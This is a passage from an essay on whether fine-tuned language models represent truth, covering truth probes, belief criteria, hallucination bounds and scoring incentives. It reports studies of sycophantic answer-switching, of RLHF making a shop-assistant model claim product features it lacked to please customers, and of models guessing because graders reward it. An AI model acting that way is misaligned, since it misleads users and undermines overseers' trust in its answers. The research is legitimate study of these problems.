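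The formula is also older than language models. Physicists know its exponential form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that control theorists had reached related results by 2007. They used the formula to choose actions for machines rather than to predict text.

### Shanahan's case that little changes

Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that fine-tuning hardly affects the claim that a language model only models which words tend to follow which. A fine-tuned model still represents the distribution of tokens in human language, though a "slightly skewed" one.

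Shanahan imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. A base model given "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to continue with lavish praise or a crude insult. If raters are told to favour political neutrality, the fine-tuned model might continue with "a well-known politician". A user of the base model is in effect asking which words are most likely to come next in human text, and fine-tuning narrows the question to words that raters would approve of. According to Shanahan, the user doesn't get the model's opinion of Frump in either case.

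The penalty formula has the same two parts, with π₀ representing what people tend to write and exp(r/β) representing what raters approve of. It can even be accurate to call the skew "slight". When the probability of the true answer in the table rises from 0.1 to 0.94, the new distribution diverges from the old one by only about 2.8 bits over the whole answer, but the model goes from usually wrong to usually right.

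Shanahan supports the claim by comparing a fine-tuned model to a base model trained on a dataset to which raters and users have added enough text they like to outweigh the rest. This comparison works well for Frump but less well for RLVR, because the added text would have to contain correct solutions that perhaps nobody has written. Any distribution over texts matches some imaginable collection of texts, so even a program that only printed correct sums would count as a model of a suitable dataset. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned model has any particular limit.

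A thought experiment then reverses the comparison by supposing that a language model is built with no pretraining, only an astronomical number of raters and geological time. At first the raters see random tokens. Occasionally a fragment such as "the cat" appears by chance, the raters favour it, and it becomes more common. Phrases and eventually whole sentences follow, until the model can do what a conventionally trained one can. Shanahan concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that made it, though the process matters too.

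This conclusion weakens a favourite argument of sceptics, who infer what a model lacks from the fact that its developers trained it to predict tokens. If approval alone could produce the same model as next-token prediction, that inference is unsound. Enthusiasts likewise can't infer that a model has gained a grasp of truth merely because its developers trained it on rewards, so both sides have to examine the model itself.

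Shanahan's main argument is that a language model on its own has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. This argument doesn't depend on the training objective, so it still applies in the thought experiment. Fine-tuning with human approval doesn't obviously provide that access, because raters can approve of a false statement. But Shanahan also imagines a system that generates hypotheses about an image, verifies them, perhaps by asking a person, and then fine-tunes its language model not to make the statements that proved false. Shanahan writes that talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic" there. Like this imagined system, RLVR uses the result of a check to change the weights, although most of its verifiers check mathematics and code rather than claims about the physical world.

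### The dispute over "just a next-token predictor"

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reply to Shanahan that a new use becomes a thing's function when its makers modify it to serve that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have changed the basic formula to suit them, so its function is still to displace water. Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models to Play-Doh, because developers keep adjusting them to answer questions and give advice. By this test, fine-tuning changes a model's function, whereas prompting a base model to hold a conversation changes only how it is used.

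They also challenge the sceptic to explain why the description should stop at tokens. At the lowest level the model only multiplies and adds numbers, yet nobody calls it just a number cruncher, because pretraining shaped the arithmetic to predict tokens. Fine-tuning then shapes the token predictions to answer questions, so by the same reasoning we should describe the model as answering questions.

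The argument rebuts the claim that a fine-tuned model is "just" a next-token predictor, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning adds much ability. Play-Doh became a toy with little change to the dough. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) considers whether fine-tuning could give a model a function that involves the world as well as words, and objects that fine-tuning is not what made these models impressive. GPT-3 beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks before it was fine-tuned itself. One of Piper's readers similarly objected that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions and that almost all the information is already in the base model. Piper's article instead credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour we observe to what developers do after pretraining.

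Ouyang and colleagues' results fall in between. A few worked examples in the prompt made GPT-3 noticeably better at following instructions, but people still preferred InstructGPT's answers to the prompted model's 71% of the time. GPT-3 evidently had much of the ability already, and fine-tuning made it far easier to use. The reader's objection is harder to defend for RLVR runs on the scale of R1-Zero's, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from text.

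Lin looks at the deployed system instead of the training objective. When a product lets the model call tools and feeds the results back to it, a sequence of token predictions can serve as a policy for acting, much as in the formal description of RLVR. Lin also uses DeepSeek's R1 to show where fine-tuned behaviour is stored. In DeepSeek's official app, R1 refuses some politically sensitive questions or gives the party line, partly because of its weights and partly because of separate filters. Removing the filters would not remove the refusals that come from the weights, but other groups reduced these by fine-tuning the published weights on factual answers to those questions, while keeping the model's reasoning ability.

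Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, arguing that even the base model is not "just" a predictor in any sense that separates it from people. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and according to predictive coding, an influential theory, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. Yet someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum, not about reproduction or the next sensation. The goal that shaped a system and the steps it carries out are different levels of description.

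As an example of what happens inside a model, Alexander cites a study by Anthropic's researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will end, a plain case of next-token prediction. They found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating one curve against another. The training objective did not specify this method. The example shows that a predictor can contain a real calculation, though counting characters is much simpler than reasoning about the world. Alexander leaves the differences between tokens and sense data for another essay.

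*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the mistake that Alexander describes the Redescription Fallacy. People commit it when they conclude that a model can't have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely next-token predictions or linear algebra. Determining whether a model has the capacity takes experiments on what trained models do and how they work inside.

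### The sense in which premise 2 is true

Premise 2 is true of the output format, which all three methods leave unchanged. Shanahan calls next-token prediction an engineering fact, which Lin and Grzankowski et al. do not dispute. Any limit that comes from producing an answer one token at a time will therefore remain after fine-tuning, unless the surrounding system removes it.

As a claim about the goal of training, premise 2 holds for supervised fine-tuning and fails for reward-based methods. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, argues that a model's output is still a statistical guess at what should come next, whatever training methods developers have added. But reward-based training changes what "should" means. When a base model gives "white" a probability of 1/2 after "Snow is", we can compare that number with how often documents continue that way. The reward-trained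 model gives the true answer in the table a probability of 0.94, although 90% of the answers in human writing were false. That probability reflects how strongly training has favoured an answer that passes the check. The model still gives probabilities for tokens, but it no longer predicts how a document would continue. This change can also affect how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

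The step to premise 3 depends on the third meaning of "token predictor", which is a claim about the model's inner workings. None of the three objectives settles whether that claim is true. Pretraining can reward an accurate internal picture of the facts whenever it helps predict the text, and RLVR can reward one whenever it helps pass the check, but neither guarantees that the model will form one. To show that a fine-tuned model has nothing inside it that tracks the truth, a sceptic will have to examine its internal states.

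## Whether the model represents truth

Shanahan's case for premise 3, that a token predictor has no concept of truth, begins with a geography question. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary program built on a language model, and it gives the same answer. She might now say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

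Bob can check whether his answer is true by looking it up, asking someone better informed, arguing the point or going to see for himself, and other people can use the same methods to correct him. BOT's language model can do none of this. It gives "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan argues that this is different in kind from knowing where Burundi is. The model also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", though those words don't state a fact that anyone could know. It performs the same operation in both cases, and only the people who wrote the training text or read the output treat the sentence about Burundi as something that can be true.

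The two cases illustrate Shanahan's point that a bare model has no access to a reality it could check its words against, which is hard to dispute. But Shanahan adds that none of the model's internal mechanisms can be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. This is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the lack of access. Like Alexander, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model trained only to predict text may still track the truth because doing so helps with prediction.

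### Shanahan's hierarchy of systems

Shanahan originally claimed that the word "belief" does not always suit what a model outputs, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. Some readers took this to mean that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that view and regrets wording that seemed to rule out calling language models intelligent.

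How well the word "belief" fits depends on the system. Shanahan's hierarchy starts with the bare model, which does nothing until another program runs it. The next level is a chatbot that exchanges text with a user. The word fits a little better here because the chatbot behaves in some way, but it can't walk over to a pot, look in and report whether the pot is full of water. Shanahan regards scenes like this, in which someone finds something out and then acts or speaks differently, as the original context for the word. Talk of belief needs fewer caveats at each higher level, as systems gain image input, then actions such as retrieving web pages or running code, and finally a physical or simulated body.

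Neither essay draws a conclusion about superintelligence. The hierarchy supports premise 3 for a bare model but undermines premise 5, because it allows additions to the model to supply some of what the model lacks.

### Four things that "represents truth" can mean

Experiments on the inside of language models bear on premise 3, but they are easy to over-read in either direction unless four claims are kept apart:

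- **Correlation:** some pattern inside the model differs reliably between true and false statements. This is enough for truth-tracking.
- **Use:** the pattern affects what the model outputs.
- **Belief:** the pattern plays the role that beliefs play in a person, which includes fitting together logically and guiding action.
- **Concept:** the model can think about truth as such, for example by distinguishing what is true from what people say.

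Premise 3 is only that the model has no concept of truth. Shanahan also claims that the model's internal mechanisms don't correlate with truth, which researchers can test with a tool called a probe.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe is a small separate program that tries to read something off them. To build one for truth, researchers follow four steps:

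1. They collect statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where the model can combine information from the whole sentence.
3. They fit a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each activation, so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores.
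4. They keep the direction fixed and test it on statements about other subjects.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the probe as:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for the statement, μ is the average over the training statements, w is the fitted direction, and σ is the function that turned reward differences into probabilities in RLHF. Suppose there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1). A statement with h − μ = (1, −0.5) would score 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.92. The language model's own weights do not change.

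The fourth step matters most. Poulis and colleagues fitted some of their probes to 1,116 statements, using 4,096 activations for each. With more activations than statements, some direction will almost always perfectly separate the statements labeled true from those labeled false, even if the labels are random. Only success on new statements, preferably on new subjects, shows that the direction reflects something general.

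Many studies report a score called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

### Early evidence of a correlation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and answers it once with "Yes" and once with "No". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises:

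loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second prevents the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets, these probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true, so Burns and colleagues scored the method using the more accurate of the two labellings. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt, rather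 than the falsehoods in it, may have caused the drop. In either case, the activations contained correct answers to some questions that the model answered wrongly.

Such probes might detect likely text rather than truth, since true sentences are usually more common than false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this on Meta's Llama 2 models, using simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

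When a statement is negated, the likely wording is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it would make the sentence false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, and on datasets like this one those probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. The truth probes were therefore detecting something other than likelihood.

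This is strong evidence against Shanahan's claim about internal mechanisms, at least for simple facts. It doesn't show that the models distinguish truth from widespread opinion, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial statements, where truth and opinion agree.

### Probes that fail on the word "not"

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell's earlier one, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no sentences with "not". On a dataset of common facts, their probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, even after some training on other negated sentences. A probe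 that gives a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" may have learned only that Paris and France go together.

Later work traced much of this problem to the layer that researchers probe. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities in a 32-layer version of Llama 3.1. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but got nearly all negated ones backwards (AUROC near 0). In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The model seems to calculate first whether the words belong together and then whether the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression across the layers of a Llama 2 model.

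*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. So although Levinstein and Herrmann's result shows that high accuracy on one dataset proves little, language models may still contain something better than word association.

### How far the correlation extends

The most recent studies find that truth directions carry over to many new subjects but fail on some simple statements. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 also worked on statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. When they first asked the model whether the statement was correct, the score rose to 1. But the direction failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which require counting as well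 as geography. A probe trained on the same task with only two cities, which the model could solve without really counting, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but in a different form.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but failed on sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again, posing as a highly qualified user who preferred another answer. When the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. The probes detected these lies with an AUROC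 of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

The label depends on whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, so this tests honesty more than accuracy. The result is still evidence against the idea that one direction represents what the model takes to be true in every situation. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, but it may have done so by adding up several narrower directions.

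Fine-tuning contributed to the failure. Before Llama's chat training, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight models. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one. Training on human approval had moved sycophantic answers further from other falsehoods in the model's internal states, so it did more than lightly filter the output.

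Conversation also makes probing harder. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but less well when the lie came earlier.

Most of these tests use statements that researchers wrote. Detecting from a model's activations that its own answer is wrong would be more useful in practice. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models with two to three billion weights. They had the models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to detect whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers were equally likely to be followed by "True", so the probe couldn't succeed by using other differences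 between them, such as a tendency for wrong answers to be longer.

The probes had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.74 on a question set they had not seen in training, and between 0.57 and 0.68 on another set about more obscure subjects. These scores are better than chance but far too low for a reliable lie detector. A conventional probe of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.77 on the trivia it was trained for but only 0.54 on the obscure questions, while the new probe scored 0.76 and 0.65. Some of the accuracy that earlier studies reported for models' own answers probably came from superficial cues.

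### Whether the model uses the information

A probe might find information that the model doesn't use. In the extreme case, a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the input text from the activations, then classify it as true or false using facts stored in the probe. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes this worry and the standard way to address it, which is to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

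Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about Spanish words. Their prompt gave the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. As the model read a false statement, they added a truth direction to its activations at certain points. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, adding a direction found using only statements about cities had an effect of 0.85. Subtracting that direction from the activations as the model read true statements had an effect of 0.97.

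The direction came from one subject and changed the model's judgements about another, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the model uses a representation of truth. In the same model, a direction found using likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, even though probes based on such text were poor at identifying truth. Likelihood and truth are closely correlated for ordinary statements about Spanish words, so part of the first direction's larger effect may also come from likelihood.

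Altering activations along a truth direction appears to have much less effect on what a model says when it hasn't been asked to judge a statement. Ying and colleagues did this to an 8-billion-weight Llama model as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one subject increased this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general truth direction reduced it by about 7%. These shifts changed the model's confidence but seldom its answer.

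The two experiments suggest that a truth direction strongly affects how a model judges a sentence but has little effect on how it recalls a fact. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and methods. Still, a sceptic can fairly say that nobody has found a single internal representation of truth that controls everything a model writes.

### Whether the model has beliefs

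Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state matches the facts on questions that the model should get right. | Strong for simple statements, weaker for the model's own answers |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases the sentence. | Poor on negation in early layers, good in middle layers |
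| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects. | Good across several kinds of truth, poor on counting and sycophancy |
| Use | The state helps to determine the output. | Large effects on TRUE/FALSE labels, small effects on factual answers |

No single criterion is enough to show that a model represents truth. Properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners" would also pass an accuracy test on any usable dataset, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth, for example by checking that a model is consistent on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. But a model could be perfectly consistent about a fictional world.

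Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have at least part of what belief requires. They take five conditions from theories of mental representation: an internal state should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and owe its role to a process of selection. In their view, language models meet all five. Probes provide evidence that internal states carry information about the world, and experiments that alter activations provide evidence that these states cause behaviour. As evidence of mirrored structure, they cite a study of text-only models in which the relations between internal representations of colour words partly matched the similarities people see between colours. They compare training to natural selection because training keeps the weights that reduce the loss.

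One objection to the comparison with natural selection is that pretraining keeps weights because they predict text, so the resulting states may have the function of representing what people write rather than how things are. But Goldstein and Levinstein's broader case doesn't depend on this condition, because they test the models against rival theories, most of which don't mention selection.

Even on their account, representing something is not enough for believing it. Beliefs also help explain what someone does in pursuit of their goals, so a model would need stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive, but they leave the question open. Stability matters because if a sycophantic model gives one answer on its own and another to a user who claims to have a doctorate, it is unclear which answer it believed, if either.

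Poulis and colleagues found a similar instability inside the model. For simple facts, they found one truth direction when the statement stood alone and another, almost at right angles to it, when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. A person can also think harder about a claim when asked about it, so this difference doesn't rule out belief, but it does make it harder to identify any one internal state as the belief.

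Shanahan's more basic objection is that a system has a belief about the world only if it can revise that belief in response to evidence from the world. A bare model with fixed weights responds only to the text it is given. Better probes could not overcome this objection, but additions to the system might.

### Whether the model has the concept of truth

No probe experiment directly tests whether a model has the concept of truth. A model could track truth without having the concept, just as a thermometer carries information about temperature without having the concept of temperature. Marks and Tegmark's experiment comes closer to a direct test, since the model applied the labels TRUE and FALSE largely in line with its internal state. But applying a word to simple sentences is a small part of having the concept. Someone who has the concept also understands that a claim everyone accepts might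 be false, and knows what would count as finding out whether it is.

The best test would use statements on which truth and common opinion differ. Such statements are hard to collect because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, researchers need general agreement that a statement is true before they can label it as true. Arithmetic partly avoids this problem, since a long sum can be correct even if nobody has ever written it down. The arithmetic results favour the sceptic. Poulis and colleagues found a clear truth direction for sums with one operation, but for sums with three, when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on such sums had an AUROC of only 0.59. The model had to work out each sum as it read, without writing down intermediate steps, so the weak result may reflect how little it could calculate rather than the lack of a representation of whether the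 sum was correct.

Premise 3 is therefore defensible only under a strict definition of "concept", such as Shanahan's requirement that a speaker be able to check words against the world. A bare model has no concept of truth in that sense. But the experiments refute the stronger claim that nothing in such a model tracks the truth, and much of the appeal of the argument against superintelligence comes from that claim.

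## Training for correctness, and whether superintelligence needs a concept of truth

Pretraining can produce internal states that track the truth, but it only requires those states to help predict text. Fine-tuning can also require them to be true, because developers decide what to reward. The case that a model has a concept of truth may therefore be stronger if it was trained to be right than if it was trained to continue text, which matters for premise 3. Premise 4, that superintelligence needs such a concept, has to be tested separately.

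### Truth as a standard for a model's states

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that fine-tuning can turn a model's internal representations into beliefs. Their argument rests on the idea that a belief is defective simply because it is false, while most other mental states can be false without being defective. For example, someone with a different job can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake even if it made them more confident in the kitchen.

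By this test, a pretrained model has no beliefs, because its states are defective only if they lead to the wrong probabilities for the next token. This includes any model of the world it builds. An inaccurate but simpler model of the world would not be defective if it predicted the training text better.

RLHF can change the standard of correctness. When raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, so truth becomes part of what those states are supposed to achieve. Hofweber and colleagues think that camera input could have a similar effect, as could training on text that developers chose because it was true, but not on text that merely happened to be true. They add that the new standard also requires consistency. Web text is full of contradictions, so a model can learn it well without being consistent, but contradictory answers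 cannot all be true.

They also acknowledge a problem with their own argument, since raters can only reward what they believe to be true. They don't resolve it, but they note that human perception raises a similar problem because people perceive how things appear, which may differ from how they are. RLVR partly avoids the problem because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the theorem.

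Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only what a model's states are for, not how well they work. Just as a slow clock is still supposed to tell the right time, a fine-tuned model could have truth as its standard and still say many false things. Its accuracy therefore has to be measured separately.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) take the opposing view in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, arguing that language models are indifferent to truth. They borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which involves only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims, and argue that language models clearly produce at least one kind. Greater accuracy would not refute them, because bullshit need not be false.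 Frankfurt makes this point in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about their article.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a way to measure indifference. They used 1,200 scenarios from a simulated shop, in which a small Llama model advised a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 5G support. The customer could directly see only the prices. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each scenario. In one, the model's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, in another that it lacked it, and in the third the information was missing. They then compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The 8-billion-weight model claimed that the product had the feature in these shares of cases:

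| Model's private information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The false claims could have come from confusion about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to the customer. It is near 1 when the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. An honest speaker scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, who has to keep track of the truth to contradict it. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the facts, more than it had lost track of them.

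This counts against the idea that language models are simply indifferent to truth. Before RLHF, the model's claims depended strongly on the information it had, and RLHF weakened that link. Hicks and colleagues could answer that such a link doesn't amount to concern for truth. But then a model could be indifferent to truth and still be reliable, and the sceptic needs it to be unreliable to explain why it would fall short of superintelligence.

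The result is just as much a problem for anyone who expects fine-tuning to make truth the standard. The training rewarded customer satisfaction when customers could not check what the model had told them, and it succeeded by that measure, with more than 80% of answers receiving the top rating. It also made the model's habit of stating truths selectively to mislead more harmful. For example, an answer might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A verifier that checked each sentence separately would pass such an answer.

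The shop was designed to make satisfaction conflict with honesty, and the models were small. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF increased four kinds of misleading language by only about 8% to 10% each.

### Why base models make things up

Developers who want truthful answers start from a base model that will inevitably produce some hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods, usually stated with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on hallucinations that holds even if the training text contains no errors.

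The proof uses the fact that a model able to write only valid statements could also recognise them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of possible errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that:

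error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is the share of its test answers that are wrong. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's own text scores above the threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model produced high-probability statements too often, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the loss, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

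For each person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements on the test and δ is zero, at least 19.5% of its own statements about birthdays will be false. A simpler rule of thumb applies to facts with no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom be wrong about capital cities, which appear many times.

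The proof gives the sceptic less support than it seems to, because it doesn't depend on next-token prediction. The errors come from fitting the distribution of text, and Kalai and colleagues remark that people also produce words one at a time. The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable after fine-tuning. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The bound allows this because the program's δ is large, since it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text. To stop inventing facts, a model has to depart from the distribution of human text, and reward-based fine-tuning allows it to do that.

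### Grading that rewards guessing

Fine-tuning has reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them, and Kalai and colleagues blame much of the problem on how developers grade models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave credit only for a right answer, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer. The usual RLVR reward works the same way.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0, the expected score of guessing is:

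0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × L

With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses L points, the guess's average score falls to zero when 0.9 × L = 0.1, or L = 1/9. In general, an answer with probability p of being right scores better on average than "I don't know" only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

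| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the 10% guess | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 1/9 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | 90% |

A very small penalty is therefore enough to discourage wild guesses, but discouraging a guess that is 70% likely to be right takes a penalty of more than 2.3 points. No single penalty suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question.

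Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, so they had some information about their own uncertainty. But at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored.

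The same experiment showed how grading can discourage a method that reduces errors. Each model answered a question twice and gave its answer only if the two attempts agreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the method improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

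Newer models still guess when they lack the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, a rate of 59% on a measure of how often this happens. Only one model scored higher than Astra for factual accuracy on the same benchmark, so greater accuracy has not eliminated guessing. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a far lower figure for one of Google's models on that benchmark, but it is unclear whether the two percentages measure the same thing.

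### Training a model to know when it may be wrong

Developers can also change the reward used in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². The average reward for the 10% guess is 0.01 if the model states 10% confidence, but −0.63 if it states 90%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so it can state its confidence honestly without giving up accuracy.

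Damani and colleagues used the new reward to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained by ordinary RLVR. The two models were almost equally accurate (62.1% and 63.0%). The improvement in the gap partly carried over to new subjects. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary RLVR and 0.21 with the new reward.

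Getting one model to adjust to different stakes has been harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the difficulty to the advantage formula that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a group of only right and wrong answers gets the same advantages whether the penalty for a wrong answer is zero or nine points, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty. The researchers dropped the division and adjusted the rewards to keep training stable. When users raised the requested accuracy from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-weight model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

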